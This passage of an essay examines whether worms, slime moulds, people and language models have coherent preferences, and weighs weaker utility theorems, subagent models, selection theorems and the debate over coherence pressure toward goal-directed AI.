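A worm that ignored the food and swung its head evenly between the two streams would always spend half its pumps in each. It would pass the test on any number of budgets, including the 11 in this test, because splitting every budget equally between the foods maximises the product of the amounts eaten. High power against random choice wouldn't rule out this habit, but the real worms weren't following it, because the share of pumps they spent on each food changed with its price.

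Other experiments with the same species found less consistent preferences. Katzen and colleagues report that its preferences between pairs of odours are mostly transitive, but with many exceptions, and that adding a third option sometimes changes those preferences. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces such inconsistencies to single sensory neurons.

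In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single-celled organism with no neurons. They offered it foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which it avoids. Its preferences between pairs of foods were transitive. But when the researchers added a third, inferior food, it became more likely to choose one of the original two, much as people do when faced with a decoy.

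A creature can pass one test and fail another, and we can't learn much from either result about how capable it is. A worm choosing between two foods has far fewer opportunities to be inconsistent than a person choosing a career, so its consistent choices don't show that worms are closer than people to maximising utility in general.

### Language models and forced choices

A language model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so researchers can collect far more choices from it than from a person. Early tests of GPT models mostly used small sets of budget problems. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected far more choices.

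Researchers wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred and required them to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. From the answers, they estimated a utility for each outcome and an amount of random noise that makes the language model's picks vary.

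For the largest language models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. The models still aren't fully consistent, since 500 outcomes form more than 20 million sets of three, and a rate of 1% would mean about 207,000 cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues found other signs of coherence, which generally grew stronger in more capable models. A more capable model's utility for a lottery tended to be closer to the lottery's expected utility. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models' answers matched the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. For two versions of GPT-4o, the estimated utilities stayed largely the same when the researchers changed the language, the wording or the labels of the options.

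Their evidence for completeness is weaker. They measured how consistently a model favoured one outcome across different presentations of the same pair, and treated greater decisiveness as a sign of more complete preferences. As they acknowledge, decisive answers could still form a random pattern. A forced choice also leaves out the option of having no preference.

They discuss one pattern that could reveal such a case. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was listed first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it consistently picked the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it consistently picked the car. They concluded that GPT-4o was indifferent when it picked the first option in both orders. As evidence, they showed that their estimates of its preferences predicted new choices better when they treated these results as ties.

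But the same pattern fits a preferential gap, which a large enough sum can also overcome. Offering $3,001 instead of $3,000 would help distinguish a gap from exact indifference, because if GPT-4o is exactly indifferent at $3,000, the extra dollar should be enough to make it choose the money.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports near-perfect completeness for most of the models it covers, in choices between portfolios. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to 1.000, where 1 means no cycles. Testing only completeness and transitivity would have missed two problems. All but one of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tended to favour the first option on the menu when two options were nearly identical. The models also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which in this setting is closely related to condition α.

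### One noisy ranking or several

When a language model's choices form a cycle, the usual explanation is that the model has a single ranking and sometimes departs from it by chance. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this explanation on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked about every pair from four sets of 50 items (jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives), using four wordings and both orders for each pair.

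If noise affects all items equally, a model that clearly prefers soup to salad, and less clearly prefers salad to fish, should prefer soup to fish at least as clearly as it prefers soup to salad. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more often and by wider margins than chance could explain. The result held for each wording and order taken separately.

In one example from the moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured the old woman over the athlete.

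Chawla and colleagues suggest that the models switch between several rankings, each consistent, an idea that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to people. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings varied a good deal. For Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, one ranking was enough for the moral dilemmas, but its choices between jokes needed about three.

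Two points limit what we can infer from this about values. First, some models also needed several rankings for city populations, where there's a right answer, so those rankings presumably reflect different guesses. Second, the test assumes that the noise is equally large for all items, whereas Mazeika and colleagues allowed it to differ. If a model's utility for fish is very noisy, its preference for soup over fish may look weak even though it has a single ranking. But unequal noise can't explain a cycle in the picks a model makes more than half the time, because the outcome with the higher average utility should still win most comparisons.

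If the mixture explanation is right, telling a model which role to play might give more consistent results. *Revealed Rationality* recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within it. A coherence theorem could then apply to the model within each role, even if it doesn't apply across roles.

### Whether larger models are more coherent

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge the claim that coherence increases with scale. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They then had models choose between each version in 100 of these "ladders" and the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers a better version to a worse one should choose the better version over any given rival at least as often as it chooses the worse one.

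When asked to compare two versions of the same statement directly, models chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of the seven-step curves never went down. That share was lowest, at 10.1%, for a model without the usual instruction-following training, and highest, at 80.1%, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on.

Size didn't predict success. Among three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, the middle one did best:

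| Version | Curves that never went down, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three versions, but this wasn't universal. GLM-4.5, another model in the study, did worse with reasoning on (70.7%) than off (79.5%).

These pass rates need to be read as carefully as those for people. A curve fails if it dips once, even if only one answer in 20 changed. A model that always picks the rival statement passes, because its curve is flat. Ajayi and colleagues note that Opus 4.6's average curve was notably flat, so some of its passes may reflect little response to the improvements. Using tests less sensitive to small dips, they found a clear upward trend in 77.2% of cases. The models' choices track the quality of the options, but less reliably than a single utility function would require.

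Some of the reversals may also come from preferential gaps rather than inconsistent preferences. Ajayi and colleagues observe that the models usually answered decisively, which counts against the idea that they were choosing at random. But a model could still be making an arbitrary choice in the same way every time.

*The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper, gives "incoherence" a different meaning, the share of a model's errors that come from random variation rather than consistent bias. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has no incoherence in this sense. A model that always makes the pizza diner's circular picks would also show no random variation, although no utility function with a strict preference fits those picks. A finding that this kind of incoherence rises or falls with scale therefore neither supports nor contradicts the findings about cycles.

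### From stated choices to behaviour

Utility estimates would be more useful if they also predicted what a model does when nobody asks it to compare outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) began by repeating the forced-choice method with seven models. The utilities they estimated predicted 94.4% of the choices they had set aside for checking.

Next they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. In one version they chose an outcome that the model had ranked high, and in the other, one it had ranked low. Other language models then judged which piece was better, without knowing which outcome the writer had been promised.

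The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. The models could do better work, since work done under instructions that stressed the importance of the competition won 76.8% of the time. They also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done when the prompt named no cause.

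The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may do their best on such tasks unless something in the prompt gives them a reason to change. But the result shows that a utility function can predict a model's answers about outcomes very well without predicting how hard the model works to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices in a survey aren't evidence that the preferences influence behaviour elsewhere.

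Language models give similarly inconsistent answers when people use them to estimate someone else's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items, and how much money would make the person indifferent to exchanging one item for another. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, swapping the clock for the lamp should be worth $10 to them, provided that each dollar matters equally to them. The models' answers departed from this pattern enough that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. As with Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, the preferences inferred from the answers depend on how the question is asked.

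*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the results of revealed-preference tests on language models depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter. It also notes that the original theory concerns one agent choosing from explicit budgets, whereas these tests treat a prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase. If a model passes such a test, that is evidence that a utility function fits its answers to that kind of question in that format. To apply the theorem to its choices as an assistant or a trader, we would have to test it in those roles.

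## Weaker theorems that cover more systems

Many of the people, worms and language models in those tests fail a condition of the expected-utility theorems. A theorem with fewer conditions would cover more of them, but its conclusion would be weaker, so we need to ask what we could still predict from it.

### Several utility functions

No expected-utility theorem covers the collector who can't rank her Fabergé egg against her wedding album, because her preferences are incomplete. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann asked how much of the theory still holds without completeness. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), he was the first to treat the question systematically, and he found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He imagined someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a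 25% chance of tea, and prefers a lottery with a 25% chance of coffee and a 75% chance of tea to cocoa, but won't name the odds at which the lottery and cocoa would be equally good.

Aumann still obtained a utility function, but it works in only one direction. If the chooser prefers x to y, then x has the higher utility, but x can also have the higher utility when the chooser has no preference. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, recovered the missing information by using a set of functions instead of one:

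x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set.

For lotteries, u(x) and u(y) are expected utilities. Dubra and colleagues prove that such a set exists if the preferences satisfy the standard axioms except completeness, and the prizes form a "compact metric space", a technical condition that any finite list of prizes meets.

Suppose a fruit trader thinks a banana is worth somewhere between half an apple and two apples. Two functions are enough to represent this.

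| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 apple | 2 | 1 |
| 1 banana | 1 | 2 |
| 1¼ apples | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 apples | 4 | 2 |
| 1 pear | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| A coin flip between 1 apple and 1 banana | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The functions rank the apple and the banana differently, so the trader has no preference between them. An extra quarter of an apple doesn't change that, but a second apple does. The trader can't rank the pear against the apple or the banana, yet must prefer the coin flip to the pear, because both functions assign the coin flip a higher value. So the theorem still constrains the trader's preferences, even among options that are hard to compare.

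Dubra and colleagues show that the set of functions is unique except for changes such as adding the average of the two functions. Adding the average leaves the trader's preferences the same, because the average ranks one option above another whenever both functions do.

We lose the ability to predict choices between unranked options. Suppose a person takes the certain million in Allais's first choice and the chance of $5 million in his second. If both picks reflect firm preferences, the new theorem doesn't cover this person either, because no function fits both. But if some functions in the set make $1 million worth more than 10/11 as much as $5 million, and others make it worth less, the person has no preference in either choice and may pick either option in each. The theorem now covers these picks, but only because it would have allowed any other picks in these two choices. If we put every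 possible function in the set, no two options are ranked and any behaviour fits, just as it did when we gave the rock a constant utility function.

The gaps can also come from beliefs. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* notes that in one popular framework, preferences can be incomplete because of beliefs, tastes or both. The stallholder might think the chance of rain is somewhere between 40% and 60%. Selling umbrellas and selling sun hats are then each worth between 1.6 and 2.4, so the stallholder can't rank them. But selling sandwiches is worth 3 in either weather, so the stallholder prefers it to both.

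We can weaken the conditions further. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) also drops transitivity and continuity and keeps independence, building on a "coalitional" representation by Hara, Ok and Riella. The utility functions now form coalitions, and one option is at least as good as another if every function in at least one coalition agrees. This covers even the pizza diner. Take three functions that rank the slices as follows:

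- onion, pineapple, mushroom;
- pineapple, mushroom, onion;
- mushroom, onion, pineapple.

If any two of them form a coalition, onion beats pineapple, pineapple beats mushroom and mushroom beats onion, each by two to one. We have covered the diner by allowing cyclic preferences, the main thing the earlier theorems ruled out.

### Choosers with internal state

A set of utility functions doesn't determine what a chooser does when it can't rank two options. Wentworth proposes in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that the chooser keeps whichever option it already has. He thinks the usual theorems go wrong for many real systems because they implicitly assume that no change inside the system affects its later choices.

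One of Wentworth's examples is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. No utility function over cities fits these preferences. Wentworth splits New York into two states, one for each route. The traveller can't move directly between those two states and has no preference between them, so a preference that depended on the past has become an incomplete one.

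He then represents the chooser as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. The committee accepts a change only if it makes no member worse off. With finitely many options, any preferences that don't run in a circle can be represented by some committee of this kind. For instance, if one member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, the committee refuses to swap either topping for the other.

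Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, where the hidden state is each trader's wealth. Suppose Mia and Leo trade apples and bananas. Mia's utility is a²b and Leo's is ab², where a and b are the numbers of apples and bananas that person has. The table shows two ways of dividing 900 apples and 900 bananas between them.

| Who is richer | Mia has | Leo has | An apple is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
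| Mia | 800 apples, 600 bananas | 100 apples, 300 bananas | 1.5 bananas |
| Leo | 300 apples, 100 bananas | 600 apples, 800 bananas | ⅔ of a banana |

In each row, Mia and Leo agree on what one more apple is worth, so they have no reason to trade with each other. Suppose a visitor offers them an apple for a banana. They accept if Mia is richer, but if Leo is richer, they refuse and would rather make the opposite swap. A utility function over the market's total stock of fruit can't fit both responses, because the stock is the same in both cases.

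Still, nobody can pump fruit out of this market. Suppose a series of trades left the two of them with less fruit in total and neither worse off. They could then have divided the original fruit so that both were better off, which isn't possible in either row. So one of them must have ended up worse off and would have vetoed a trade along the way.

We lose some predictions here too. A commenter asked what the pizza committee would do if it had neither topping and had to pick one. Wentworth answered that the preferences don't determine the choice, which depends on the system's internal structure. Another commenter thought that the argument depended on the unanimous vote, since subagents that interact in other ways, such as by hijacking or retaliating, could produce almost any pattern of preferences. On that view, we learn little from knowing that a system has subagents unless we also know how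 they reach decisions. Wentworth also left the extension to uncertainty as an open problem.

### Whether the members would sign a contract

The committee can't be money-pumped, but it can miss out on gains. Suppose one trade would lose Mia an apple and gain Leo two bananas, while another would gain Mia three apples and lose Leo two bananas. Mia would veto the first trade and Leo the second, although together the trades would leave them with two more apples and the same number of bananas. The AI researcher Nate Soares argued that sufficiently capable traders would accept both trades and share the gains. He convinced Wentworth, who wrote *Why Not Subagents?* with Lorell to set out the argument.

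In their example, the two of them share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree in advance to give up these vetoes, which would allow moves from mushroom to anchovy and from anchovy to pepperoni.

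Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and an 80% chance that they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If both always give way, Lorell loses anchovy far too often. They can fix this by randomising, so that Lorell gives up his veto with a probability of only 1/4.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Wentworth's expected utility | Lorell's expected utility |
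|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Both always give way | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Lorell gives way one time in four | 0% | 80% | 20% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Under the last agreement they end up with anchovy as often as before, and all the mushroom has become pepperoni. Both are better off.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any system that prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either. They argue that such a system can always gain from a contract that fills in its missing preferences at random, in suitable proportions. If a system has no such trio, a utility function already fits its preferences. So only a utility maximiser has nothing to gain from a contract.

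They present the argument as an intuitive sketch, not a rigorous proof, and list several assumptions. The members look only one step ahead when they trade, yet plan far ahead when they sign the contract. That would be odd for a person but could make sense if a designer or a training process set the preferences in advance. The members must also agree on how likely each offer is, and the relevant offers must have some chance of arising.

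Commenters added that contracts can be expensive and that some trades can't be undone. For example, two castaways may both want a rescue boat with room for only one. Neither will agree to die so that the other can live, however the contract balances gains and losses on average.

Thornley mainly objected that the argument considers only a short-sighted committee. He proposed a broader version of his rule that, like Petersen's, also rules out any plan that leads to something worse than another available plan. A chooser that follows it and can see that anchovy leads to pepperoni will swap the mushroom for anchovy without a contract. It may then keep the anchovy or go on to pepperoni, since it has no preference between them, but it won't stay with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. If it can't see where the first trade leads, it won't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason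 to change its preferences. Thornley accepted that a far-sighted designer might want to complete the preferences of a short-sighted machine, but he distinguished this from predicting that an advanced agent will complete its own.

Even the designer doesn't always gain. Suppose a machine has to pick A or B in one of two equally likely situations. In the first, picking B leads to an improved A, so picking A wastes an opportunity. In the second, picking A leads to an improved B, so picking B wastes one. If the machine picks A with probability p, it wastes an opportunity with probability

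0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Giving the machine a firm preference between A and B changes only p. The designer needs to believe that one situation is more likely than the other.

Wentworth replied that the real problem was knowing in advance which trades would be available. Someone who looks far ahead may still not know whether an offer of pepperoni will follow the offer of anchovy. He suspected that Thornley's small examples worked because most trades in them had no chance of happening.

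Thornley then extended his rule to uncertain trades. Suppose the fruit trader can swap an apple for a banana, with a 50% chance of a later offer of 1.1 apples for the banana. If the trader plans to take that offer, swapping gives an even chance of ending up with a banana or 1.1 apples. Under the first function in the earlier table, swapping is worth 1.6 and keeping the apple is worth 2. Under the second, swapping is worth 1.55 and keeping the apple is worth 1. Since neither choice is better under both functions, the trader may do either.

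A commenter objected that keeping the apple still looks wasteful, because swapping gives something better half the time and something unranked otherwise. Thornley answered that if we always preferred options for this reason, our preferences would be circular. A banana would beat an even chance of a slightly smaller banana or a slightly larger apple, and that gamble would beat an apple. By the same reasoning, an apple would beat an even chance of a slightly smaller apple or a slightly larger banana, and that gamble would beat a banana.

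I think Thornley is right that nothing forces a chooser with incomplete preferences to complete them. The contract argument is more convincing for groups of people who get the same kinds of offers many times and can make binding agreements cheaply. Wentworth and Lorell draw a testable conclusion about markets: if a real market doesn't behave like a single utility maximiser, someone could profit by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains.

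### What selection favours

A designer, a market or natural selection can shape an agent that never reflects on its own preferences. Wentworth's programme in *Selection Theorems* starts from such processes. Its aim is to find which type signature a process would favour across a broad class of environments, without assuming that an agent has a utility function or a set of beliefs.

One of his examples is the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to bet. Suppose gamblers bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and win or lose the amount they stake. A gambler who maximises expected money bets everything on heads each time, and has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten tosses. A gambler who always bets 20% of their money on heads grows it by about 2% per toss in the long run, faster than with any other fixed share. After many tosses, the richest of the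 gamblers who bet fixed shares will almost certainly be the one whose share is closest to 20%. That gambler behaves as if maximising the expected logarithm of money, even if they chose their share out of habit.

Here the selection process produces the utility function. But this holds only when the process rewards long-run growth and the bets multiply a gambler's wealth. If the casino closed after one toss and kept only the gamblers who had doubled their money, it would keep those who had bet everything and won.

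Wentworth used the programme to explain why people don't behave like utility maximisers. He accepted that evolution favours agents that don't waste resources, and blamed the mismatch on implicit assumptions in the existing theorems that he thinks are too strong to apply to people, such as the assumption that the agent has no internal state. He hopes that better theorems will yield a signature that fits people.

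This could explain a diner whose choice depends on what he ate yesterday. It's less clear how it would explain the Allais choices, which people make one after the other on paper. We also risk protecting the argument from evidence if we blame each failed prediction on another hidden assumption. To avoid this, a new theorem would have to state its assumptions and rule out some behaviour that people could have shown. A reader who returned to the essay a couple of years later still found it valuable but hadn't seen much research on selection theorems in the meantime.

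### Starting from good performance

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues prove a theorem that starts from what a system can achieve. Any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. An agent performs well enough if its regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible performance, stays within a fixed bound. The agent is a policy that takes a goal, such as steering the environment into a certain state, as an input.

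An agent's success at goals can reveal its predictions. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time, and we let an agent choose between two goals for 100 pulls: the door opens at most r times, or more than r times. If the agent always picks the likelier goal, it will choose "more than r" when r is 29 and "at most r" when r is 30. We can infer from this switch that it treats the chance as about 30%, without looking inside it. If the agent makes some mistakes, the estimate is less precise. Richens and colleagues derive algorithms that recover an agent's model from its policy and its goals.

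This theorem doesn't require the agent to have complete or transitive preferences of its own, since someone else supplies the goals. It could cover a capable assistant whose stated preferences are circular. But its conclusion is about prediction, so we can't use it to infer what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal. It shows that the agent's policy must contain the information needed to simulate the environment in some form, but not that the agent has a separate world model.

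The conditions also exclude many systems. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The canteen's sealed box doesn't take goals as inputs, so we can't measure how well it achieves them. And an agent that is excellent at one task may know almost nothing about the parts of the world that don't affect that task.

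### Pressure towards coherence

Writing for AI Impacts, Katja Grace defends a weaker claim that doesn't depend on a theorem ruling out any particular behaviour. She accepts Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function over whole histories. But she thinks coherence arguments can still affect how likely different behaviours are, because they give incoherent systems, or the people around them, a reason to change how those systems behave.

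Her example is an assistant bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave. If the bot cares about gym access and money but weighs them inconsistently from one deal to the next, it and its makers have a reason to correct the inconsistency. More consistent bots might also outcompete it. We could also explain the deals by supposing that the bot wanted exactly this series, or that it enjoys saying yes.

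So Grace focuses on what produces the behaviour. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying sitting there. The other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still, but we would expect the second to drive off once the couple agree.

Grace also expects the changes to make systems more goal-directed on average, in the ordinary sense of working towards recognisable outcomes. A creature that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will more likely settle on about twelve than develop a desire for one exact sequence of red and blue balls. It will then waste less and pursue what it already wanted more effectively.

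She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. It hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. It may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences, although such a system could still face pressure from makers who have preferences.

Richard Ngo replied that we first need to know what it would mean for a real system to be a coherent expected-utility maximiser. Grace says that coherence depends on internal preferences, but she explains a preference as a tendency to produce certain outcomes. That defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's objection applies. Ngo compared utility to the health points of characters in video games. Health points have some connection to real health, and we could prove theorems about them, but those theorems wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver.

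Another commenter thought it would be a great advance to prove that good doctors should act as if patients had health points, even if the proof left terms like "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that such a proof could help doctors decide whom to treat first. He was concerned about people who use utility functions to reason about how to build an AI system, which he thinks requires a much more detailed account of how the system's concepts and desires work. This seems right to me, but it doesn't defeat Grace's argument in cases like the gym, where the waste is obvious and the makers know what they wanted the bot to do.

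Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target. He agreed that a system which already has goals, even weak or conflicting ones, has a reason to pursue them more consistently. He had been arguing against an earlier step, which infers that a system has goals because it is intelligent. He wasn't sure that GPT-3, an early large language model, cared about anything, or that a superintelligent expert system would. Grace said she had always thought coherence arguments were about the move from weak goals to strong ones. By the end, both thought that systems with goals face some pressure to pursue them more consistently, that this pressure probably disappears for systems with no goals, and that its strength for systems in between was unknown.

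A system can also reduce the pressure to become coherent by blocking a particular money pump, which another commenter noted may be easier than revising all its preferences. The gym bot could check whether each new deal is worse than one it has already been offered. It would then stop wasting money in that way, but could still value gym access inconsistently in other situations.
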